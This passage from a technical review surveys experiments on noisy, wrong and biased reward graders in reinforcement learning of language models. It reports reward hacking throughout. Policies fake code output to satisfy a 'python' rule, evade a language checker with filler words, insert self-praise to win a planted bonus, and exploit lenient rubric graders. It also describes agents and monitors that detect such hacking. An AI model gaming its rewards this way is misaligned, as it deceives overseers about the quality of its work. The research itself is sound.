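Some models tolerate much less noise. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero when the reward was reversed on 30% of problems. Youden's index was still 0.4, and at that value the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

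Plesner and colleagues used a reward that looks more like a rubric. Each programming problem had three unit tests, and an answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. They reversed verdicts with 10% probability, in four patterns.

| What the error reverses | Best score, Qwen3-8B | Best score, GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All verdicts in a group of answers | 0.891 | 0.900 |
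| One test's verdicts on every answer in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All verdicts on one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single verdicts | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing single verdicts is the closest match to a rubric grader whose marks change from run to run. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.6 points and GLM4-9B's by 3.0, about a tenth of what each model gained from clean training. The table suggests that errors on individual answers matter more than errors on whole problems, the opposite of what Lv and colleagues had expected. This is probably because an error on one answer changes the ranking within a group, while an error on the whole group preserves or reverses it. However, most rows are based on one or two training runs.

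This is fairly good evidence that consistency helps. Taking the majority vote of five independent verdicts would cut a 10% error rate to under 1% and might recover most of that lost tenth.

When Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups at higher rates, Qwen3-8B scored within about 1 point of clean training up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The test set had only 90 problems, and the data at 20% are compatible with effects from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

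Other experiments found larger losses. Gupta and Joshi describe one by El Mansouri and colleagues in which randomly reversing rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from leaving out clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy. In another experiment, by Cai and colleagues, training on noisy rewards without a correction lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a general science test from 73.9 to 43.9. Rad and colleagues held Youden's index at 0.3 and varied which type of error was more common. Their policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures, 14.6 when most were false passes, and 20.8 when trained on clean rewards.

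### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the idea that training tolerates bad rewards. They started with a set of supposedly wrong answer keys that earlier researchers had collected from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes, and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed those and trained the same model on the rest, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than after training on clean data, and about the same as when they rewarded it only for putting an answer in the required box. Using random integers as keys reduced accuracy further, to below its level before training.

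Smaller shares of wrong answer keys reduced scores by less, starting at 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. When half were wrong, GRPO and five modified algorithms all scored more than 3 points below training with correct keys on MATH-500.

A wrong answer key produces the same grading error every time a response is regraded, although Zhu and Kang call these errors noise. The policy also received 149% more reward on average with the wrong keys than with correct ones, because it already tended to write those wrong answers.

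Zhu and Kang disagree with Lv and colleagues partly because they describe similar losses differently. Lv and colleagues called the policy robust when it lost 3.8 points with rewards reversed on 40% of problems. Zhu and Kang saw a similar loss with 50% of answer keys wrong and called the data destructive. The two error rates aren't equivalent, since a wrong key doesn't reverse the rewards for a whole group because most wrong answers still fail.

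Some of the 71-point gain that makes a 3.8-point loss look small may have little to do with mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models score much lower before training when the prompt uses the official chat format, so their starting accuracy probably understates their ability. Some of the improvement would then come from learning how to present an answer, which a model can do even with a poor reward.

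Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Across five base models, policies trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected set.

### Models that improve under random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues assigned rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Such gains often did not appear in Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

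Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Suppose clipping stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise that far, so the limit never affects it, but it does affect rarer tokens. Random updates can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies, some of which are useful in Qwen's mathematics models.

The explanation remains in dispute. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributes it to contamination, meaning that Qwen may have already seen test problems in training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects contamination for its own training data, which are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives evidence that the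 starting model matters, since one version of a model changed more than another even when both trained on identical answers with identical random rewards.

A Qwen model that does well on noisy rewards may have needed little information from the reward to do so, so a noise experiment needs a comparison run with purely random rewards. Lv and colleagues effectively had one because the rewards in their 50% noise condition were random, and that run collapsed. This makes their result at 40% noise more convincing, although it covers only models that were already strong at mathematics.

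### Rules that pass wrong answers

Egashira and colleagues compared random and fixed checker errors on decimal addition and subtraction. Their two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a correct checker. Random false passes or false failures, at rates of 20% or 50%, slowed learning but mostly left final accuracy about the same.

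Gupta and Joshi then made the checker pass any answer that contained a chosen word, which is a perfectly repeatable rule. Accuracy was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training. With "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output.

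To learn what separates the two outcomes, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. They calculated each phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a correct checker would give to answers containing the phrase:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A^*(y) \;\big|\; y \text{ contains } t\,\big]$$

Here $t$ is the phrase, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of answer $y$ computed from correct verdicts. Rewarding a phrase made accuracy collapse if the phrase was common at the start and $C(t)$ was negative. If $C(t)$ was positive, accuracy usually stopped improving too early. Rare phrases with a negative $C(t)$ tended to disappear before they did any harm.

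The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one run, the checker passed wrong answers that were close to the correct number, and its rate of false passes rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full reward, and learning stalled. When the checker passed near misses on only one side of the correct number, it made fewer errors at first than in the first run, but the policy ended up worse.

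Consistent false failures did much less damage. One checker failed every answer written in English, so it rejected nearly all correct answers at the start. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic, because they still had to get the answer right to earn a reward.

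Egashira and colleagues also tried mixing in a correct checker. Using it once every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" kind of collapse required using it every second step.

### Biases planted in a rubric grader

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did a similar experiment with rubrics. Their environment, CHERRL, has two judges, both running on the model Qwen3.5-27B. One grades the answer against the rubric. The other only looks for a chosen feature and adds a bonus if the answer has it:

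$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The bonus is large, since the researchers count any clean score above 0.5 as a success. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the sum and tracked the clean score separately.

They tried four features (particular words, warm phrases such as blessings, self-praise and a rigid format) on prompts from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows instructions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It never learned to use warm phrases on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench during training, probably because it rarely produced them by chance.

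The table shows the six runs in which hacking occurred. Wang and colleagues count hacking as starting at the first step where the biased score clearly exceeded the clean one and the feature was common among the top-scoring answers. The odds ratio compares how often successful and unsuccessful answers had the feature in the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

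| Training prompts | Bonus for | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Test score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

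The policy trained on HealthBench without a bonus scored 47.4, up from 42.8 before training. The policy trained on VerInstruct without a bonus was tested on a separate benchmark, IFBench, and scored 33.3, up from 31.7. All three VerInstruct policies trained with a bonus scored lower than the untrained model.

The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers. After that, the biased score kept rising while the clean score fell or leveled off. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Use of the rigid format rose more slowly, probably because Qwen3-4B had difficulty producing it. When the researchers asked for that format directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

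Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage on both sets of prompts. This resembles the result for "python", in that a bonus for something that usually accompanies worse answers moves the policy away from good ones. Self-praise may also be hard to detect with an ordinary benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 and the clean one 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same features as the planted biases.

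They also built an agent to detect hacking from training logs. It could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and biased scores, but not the clean scores. The better of its two versions found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the rigid-format run, where the change was gradual. General coding agents were less precise, and monitors that read a fixed sample of steps missed the hacking in three runs. The main comparison included only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it does not measure false alarms. The agent also worked on logs from finished runs, which is easier than catching hacking during training.

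CHERRL shows that a known bias can spoil a rubric reward, but it doesn't include a matching run with random errors. The "clean" judge is also a language model, and the experiment wouldn't detect any biases it already has.

### Rewards that a program computes

A fixed program always gives the same answer the same score, so using one as the reward tests the value of perfect consistency directly. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a reward that counted how many of 40 phrases appeared, such as "we know that" and "let me check", and subtracted a penalty for repetition. It never checked the answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 climbed to 70.21%, close to the peak with correct rewards, so the reward would have looked excellent if the run had stopped there. Accuracy then declined because the policy had learned to keep reconsidering its reasoning from new angles, which avoided the repetition penalty,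 until it ran out of space before giving an answer.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent rewarded by F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Repeatable rewards don't always fail this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming study in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems essentially unchanged.

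### Comparing the losses

These experiments use different tasks and scales, so the fairest comparison is with the gain from clean training in the same set-up.

| Error | Kind | Before training | After clean training | After training with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of mathematics problems reversed | random | 5 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| 10% of unit-test verdicts reversed | random | 48.7 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
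| "Certainly" always passes | fixed | about 20 | 85.6 | 64.3 |
| "python" always passes | fixed | about 20 | 85.6 | 0.6 |
| Bonus for particular words, HealthBench | fixed | 42.8 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise, HealthBench | fixed | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

Random errors removed roughly 5% and 11% of the gain, while fixed errors removed between a third of it and more than all of it. However, the researchers chose fixed errors that a policy might exploit, and some of those they tried had no effect, so the table shows how much harm a consistent error can do rather than how much a typical one does. The experiment by Egashira and colleagues is the best evidence that the two kinds of error differ in their effects, because it holds the task, models and algorithm constant.

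### From mathematics to open-ended tasks

The harm from fixed biases seems to carry over to open-ended tasks, since CHERRL used medical conversations and open-ended instructions. There is less evidence that random noise is tolerable on such tasks. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions with three reward models, which picked the more helpful of two answers 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% model by about 25%.

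Those results concern accuracy more than noise, because a reward model makes the same errors each time it scores the same response. The least accurate model's scores also varied only about a third as much as the most accurate model's, and low reward variance can slow training by itself.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. It describes eight ways of corrupting a grader's verdicts on rubric criteria, each set to reverse the same expected number of verdicts, and measures how far each one turns GRPO's advantages away from the correct direction. But it does not measure a trained policy. For trained policies on open-ended tasks, the nearest evidence is still the checklist experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, in which averaging 25 scores instead of 3 made little difference except on the more ambiguous constraints.

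## Training runs that change the grader and keep the rubric

Real graders make many kinds of mistakes at once, unlike checkers in which researchers have planted a known error. The most direct way to compare real graders is to train the same policy on the same prompts and rubrics while changing only the grader. Four groups did this in 2026. If agreement with experts or with stronger judges makes a grader a better source of rewards, policies trained with the graders that agree more should perform better.

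### A weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on 12,519 medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs much more to run. The other settings were the same, including 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the prompts.

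The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 never supplied a training reward. The researchers also compared all five models with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts per field.

| Grader | Agreement with panel, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Macro-F1 with experts, medicine | Macro-F1 with experts, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 76.3 | 74.5 |
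| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel models | 95.3–97.2% | 95.8–96.9% | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The paper reports 95% to 97% "self-agreement" for the panel models, but these figures compare each model with the majority of the other two. They therefore measure agreement between models and don't show whether any grader would repeat its own verdicts.

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did. GPT-4o-mini was 4 to 6 points behind GPT-OSS-120B on agreement with the experts, but 9 to 16 points behind on agreement with the panel. These gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the two measures have different scales and the experts graded answers from older models. Still, strong models may agree with one another partly because they share habits that experts don't have.

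### The exploitation rate

To see what each policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues tested it every 25 training steps on 300 held-out prompts per field. At each test they took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit, and asked what share of that credit the panel rejected:

$$\text{Exploitation rate at test } t = \frac{\sum_{c \in N_t} w_c\, J_c}{\sum_{c \in N_t} w_c}$$

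Here $N_t$ is the set of criteria, across all the prompts, for which the training grader gives credit at test $t$ but gave none at the previous test. The weight of criterion $c$ is $w_c$, and $J_c$ is 1 if none of the three panel models gives credit for it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy newly earns credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 5 and 4, and no panel model gives credit for the one with weight 4. The exploitation rate is then 4/14, or 29%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as wrong if even one panel model agrees with it.

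With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The starting values follow roughly from the graders' error rates. By the panel's count, the untrained policy's medical answers met about 29% of the rubric. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly denies credit for 6.8%, so it would credit about 32.5%, and nearly a third of those credits would be wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share would be about a sixth. Even with 83% agreement, a lenient grader's mistakes make up a large part of the credit it gives, because most criteria start out unmet. Gupta and Joshi conclude from these and other figures that rubric graders fail mostly by crediting criteria that the answers don't meet.

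The rise during training is harder to explain by the initial error rates. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's reward had stopped. In medicine, the panel reward went from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Random grading mistakes could produce the rise without any exploitation if genuine improvements became scarce, but mistakes at a constant rate would not keep raising the training reward. The policy was apparently finding answers that GPT-4o-mini graded too generously, as the theory predicts for a systematic error.

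Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on two larger policies, the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Both earned more panel reward than the smaller policy, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench gives a separate check, because neither training grader nor the panel did the scoring. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on 1,000 conversations.

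| Training step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 350 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| Trained with GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.245 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

The two policies were level at step 50, so runs stopped then would have shown no difference between the graders. They were still only a point apart at step 200. After that, the policy trained with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, lost about a fifth of what it had gained (a quarter according to the paper's text, but 19% by its listed scores), while the other kept improving until about step 350. At the end, the first policy's improvement was 62% of the second's.

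These scores measure how well answers satisfy physicians' criteria. Strong judges without a rubric usually preferred the untrained model, even over the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

### How the graders gave too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which a training grader gave credit but no panel member did. GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence for each mistake describing why it happened, and a smaller model sorted these descriptions into three groups.

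- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the answer supplies only some of them. Most of these cases involve a criterion that joins two requirements with "and".
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The grader credits a claim that it inferred from context, or accepts a recommendation without the reason that the criterion asks for. In the bicarbonate example, it might credit answer B with explaining why the first dose is partial, because B recommends the partial dose.
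- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer discusses the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific point in the criterion.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. This suggests that the better grader has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. A grader that reads a criterion loosely probably does so every time, in which case averaging repeated verdicts would do little to correct these mistakes. However, the classification is limited because GPT-5.4 had to give a structural reason for every mistake, even a random slip.

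### A warning sign that needs no second grader

Because calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They call this sign the self-internalization gap.

1. Put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. For each answer, calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it with the rubric in view ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$) and without it ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$).
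3. Subtract the first from the second and average over all the answers:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}\big(o_{i,j}^{(t)}\big) - \ell^{\text{cond}}\big(o_{i,j}^{(t)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $o_{i,j}^{(t)}$ is the $j$-th answer to question $i$, $n$ is the number of questions and $K$ is the number of answers to each. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy becomes about as likely to generate these answers without the rubric as with it.

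The comparison works because the policy already writes answers that score well on the rubric when it can read the criteria. When shown the rubric, the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 on medical prompts, about twice the highest reward the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without seeing it. Training can therefore be seen as teaching the policy to write such answers without the rubric. Answers written with the rubric kept scoring between 0.75 and 0.83 during the GPT-4o-mini run, so they remained a stable target.

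In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel reward at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, so a developer tracking it would have known to stop.

Two curves that both rise and then flatten will correlate strongly whatever the cause, so correlations this high are weaker evidence than they appear. Agreement on when to stop is better evidence. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The signal therefore worked, but the gain was small. It also cannot detect a bad rubric, because its target is answers written to satisfy that rubric.

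### The same two graders in the opposite order

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with some of the same models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science prompts of Gunjal and colleagues with five graders, keeping the rubrics fixed. Each grader read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall rating. GPT-4o-mini then scored the policies trained on the medical prompts, using the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench.

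| Training grader | HealthBench score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 | 0.246–0.267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.299–0.320 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | 0.312–0.332 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in the Scale AI experiments, scored highest here, and the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B came third. Their scores differ by only 1.7 points and their intervals overlap slightly, but the table contains no evidence that the strong grader was better.

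One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini also did the evaluation. A policy that learns what GPT-4o-mini credits will score well when GPT-4o-mini grades the test, whether or not the credit is deserved. Liu and colleagues checked this by having GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family, regrade the saved answers. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 as graders had been virtually tied for first, at 33.9 and 33.8 out of 100. After regrading, the GPT-4o-mini policy fell to 30.8 and the DeepSeek policy to 33.2, which left the DeepSeek policy clearly ahead.

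The regrading left out the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the one needed to resolve the conflict. It would have overtaken the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini if its score had dropped by less than 1.4 points. The other policies trained with a single grader lost between 0.7 and 5.1 points, so either of the two could have ranked higher.

The regrading included a policy trained with GPT-4o, the larger model in GPT-4o-mini's family. It scored 33.5 under GPT-4o-mini and 28.5 under GLM-5.3-Flash, lower in both cases than the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini. Grading a run with GPT-4o cost $18.42, compared with about $1 for GPT-4o-mini, and brought no visible improvement.

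The graders' ratings fit the Scale AI findings. In additional runs, Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with those of a newer DeepSeek model on 25,600 answers. The two ratings were far apart on about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini's was higher in 99.6% of those cases. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say they should not. The policy argued that they could, but GPT-4o-mini still rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. GRPO can't correct a mistake like that because it cancels only uniform leniency.

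### Answer length and the amount of training

Answer length explains part of the difference between graders. Training allowed at most 1,024 tokens per answer, roughly 4,000 characters. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, 97% of the policy's answers reached a limit of that size, compared with 43% after training with GPT-4o-mini and 4% before training. When Liu and colleagues kept the limit in a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. On the full English set, with up to 8,192 tokens per answer, it scored 0.322.

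The longer limit removed most of the damage at test time, but perhaps not all of it. If most answers in a training group are cut off, the grader compares fragments and the policy rarely trains on complete answers. This would hold back GPT-OSS-120B's policy more than the others, for reasons unrelated to its grading accuracy.

However, a grader's effect on answer length varies between studies. In the Scale AI medical runs, answers became 4.1 times as long under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times as long under GPT-OSS-120B, the reverse of the order Liu and colleagues found. The two studies used different prompts, rubrics and forms of grading. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the grader for an explanation and a verdict on every criterion, while Liu and colleagues asked only for an overall number and didn't show the grader the criteria's weights.

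Controlling answer length can matter about as much as choosing a grader. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run raised its score on the 1,000-prompt test from 0.296 to 0.314 and more than halved the length of its answers. When Liu and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, policies trained with GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and with a combination of two graders all scored 0.295.

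The two studies probably differ most in the amount of training. Liu and colleagues trained for 100 steps, in which the policy wrote 6,400 answers, while in the Scale AI medical runs it wrote about a million. The Scale AI policies were still level at step 50, after roughly 100,000 answers. Liu and colleagues therefore compared their graders before the policy had much chance to find and exploit a grader's mistakes. Their starting model also hadn't been trained as a chat assistant. The publicly released chat version scored 0.308 without any rubric training, so some of the gains may come from learning to answer questions in the usual way, which a model can learn even with a mediocre grader.

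The science results avoid evaluator overlap because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. With five training runs per grader, average accuracy on half of its questions ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. GPT-4o-mini's policies reached 40.0% and DeepSeek's 34.5%, although the two graders had tied on HealthBench. Liu and colleagues also tested one policy per grader on all 198 questions, with the answer choices in ten different orders. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B both scored 38.4%, compared with 37.0% for the untrained model. The gains are so small that this test is a poor way to tell good graders from bad ones, but they do not support GPT-4o-mini's lead over GPT-OSS-120B.

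### Agreement with experts and the resulting policies

Liu and colleagues did not relate the policies' scores to the graders' agreement with experts, but Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) did so for five graders in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. Their training method, RuscaRL, shows the policy part of the rubric while it writes answers and gradually withdraws this help. To choose a grader, they compared candidates with experts on 940 criteria, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with each one. GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations and on LLMEval-Med, another clinical benchmark.

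| Grader | Kappa with experts | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The grader that agreed least with experts trained the worst policy, and the one that agreed most trained the best, though that policy tied for first on HealthBench. Kappa and the HealthBench score have a correlation of 0.84 across the five graders, but only 0.48 without the weakest. The gains practically stop above Qwen3-32B, the model Zhou and colleagues chose as a compromise between quality and cost.

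Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B have the same kappa, but the policy trained with Qwen3-30B-A3B as grader scored 7.7 points lower on HealthBench, which is more than a fifth of the total improvement from training. Sampling error in kappa can't explain much of this gap, because the margin of error with 940 criteria is about ±0.04, and even a grader with a kappa of 0.80 produced no better a policy than GPT-OSS-120B did. Unless that one run went badly, something kappa doesn't measure must have made Qwen3-30B-A3B a worse grader for training.

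Leniency is a plausible candidate. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a model of the same name and found that it wrongly credited 37% of medical criteria. It also agreed with the panel much less than a kappa of 0.74 would suggest, perhaps because it graded the whole rubric in one call, whereas Zhou and colleagues used a separate call for each criterion. Kappa counts false passes and false failures alike, so a grader that gives more false passes, which a model can exploit during training, can have the same kappa as a safer grader.

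*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the grader made little difference. Its method rewrites vague questions as specific scenarios, then writes rubrics that spell out the content the grader should look for. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same questions and rubrics with each of three graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the trained models on two parts of Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, and on PLawBench, a test of legal reasoning.

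| Training grader | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The smallest grader did about as well as the others, with scores differing by less than two points on every test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliable, discriminating use of a rubric matters more than a grader's general ability. Rubrics that contain the necessary facts also make grading easier, so a small model may be enough for them but not for vaguer criteria.

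Training improved scores by only 1.8 to 5.7 points, so a difference of one or two points between graders isn't negligible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded both the training and the test, an advantage GPT-4o-mini also had in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, yet the policy trained with it came last or tied for last on all three tests. Using the same model as grader and evaluator therefore doesn't always inflate a score enough to change the ranking.

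In a separate check on 100 verdicts, Qwen3-235B agreed with human annotators 83% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 81% of the time, but their mistakes were mostly opposite. Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 16 criteria and wrongly failed one. Claude wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18, which is unusual because rubric graders tend to err by accepting. In theory, false passes should do more damage, but the policy trained with Qwen3-235B did at least as well on every test as the one trained with Claude. Sixty training steps may have been too few for the policy to exploit Qwen3-235B's leniency. Claude also tended to reward longer answers, which more often hit the length limit at test time.

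### How far agreement predicts policy quality

Each study used a different scale, so the table compares the improvement that the worst and best graders produced within each one.

| Study | Test | Answers written in training | Gain with worst grader | Gain with best grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | HealthBench | 6,400 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | about 61,000 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
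| Zhou and colleagues | HealthBench | about 180,000 | 21.9 | 33.2 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | HealthBench | about 1,000,000 | 6.3 | 10.2 |

In each study, training with the worst grader still produced between about half and two thirds of the gain from training with the best one. Graders with mediocre agreement are therefore useful, at least for a while, and replacing one with a better grader can improve results substantially.

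Higher grader agreement predicted a better policy in the two studies where it varied widely. The graders in the RuscaRL experiment had kappas from 0.58 to 0.80. If the panel marks 29% of medical criteria as met, the Scale AI figures convert to a kappa with the panel of about 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B, nearly the same range. Raising kappa from around 0.6 to the upper 0.7s seems worth paying for. Between 0.74 and 0.80, agreement did not predict which grader was better, and the two policies that differed most were trained with graders that had equal kappas.

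These HealthBench and Arena-Hard comparisons rest on one training run per grader. The published intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between repeated training runs. The variation between runs may be large. In one series of runs by Liu and colleagues, relaxing a filter to remove 2% of answers instead of 5% lowered the score by almost six points, more than the spread among their five graders. Differences of one to three points are therefore weak evidence in either direction. The 11-point gap between the best and worst RuscaRL graders is harder to attribute to chance. The Scale AI result is smaller, but the same pattern of exploitation appeared in both fields and at three policy sizes.

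Replacing one grader model with another changes more than agreement, so none of these experiments isolates agreement as the cause. They provide even less evidence about repeat consistency, which none of them varied separately.

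## Benchmark agreement of holistic judges and reward models, and the policies they train

Few experiments so far relate a rubric grader's agreement to the policy it trains. Graders that give each answer one overall score have been studied for longer. Some are language models prompted to act as judges, and others are reward models, which learn from preferences between answers. Developers often choose among them by benchmark accuracy, expecting a more accurate grader to train a better policy.

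### Judges trained to match a stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a team from Meta and Yale separate from the one that wrote *Judging the Judges*, tested this expectation in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using judges that all had the same target. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judgment with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce about 164,000 of its scores.

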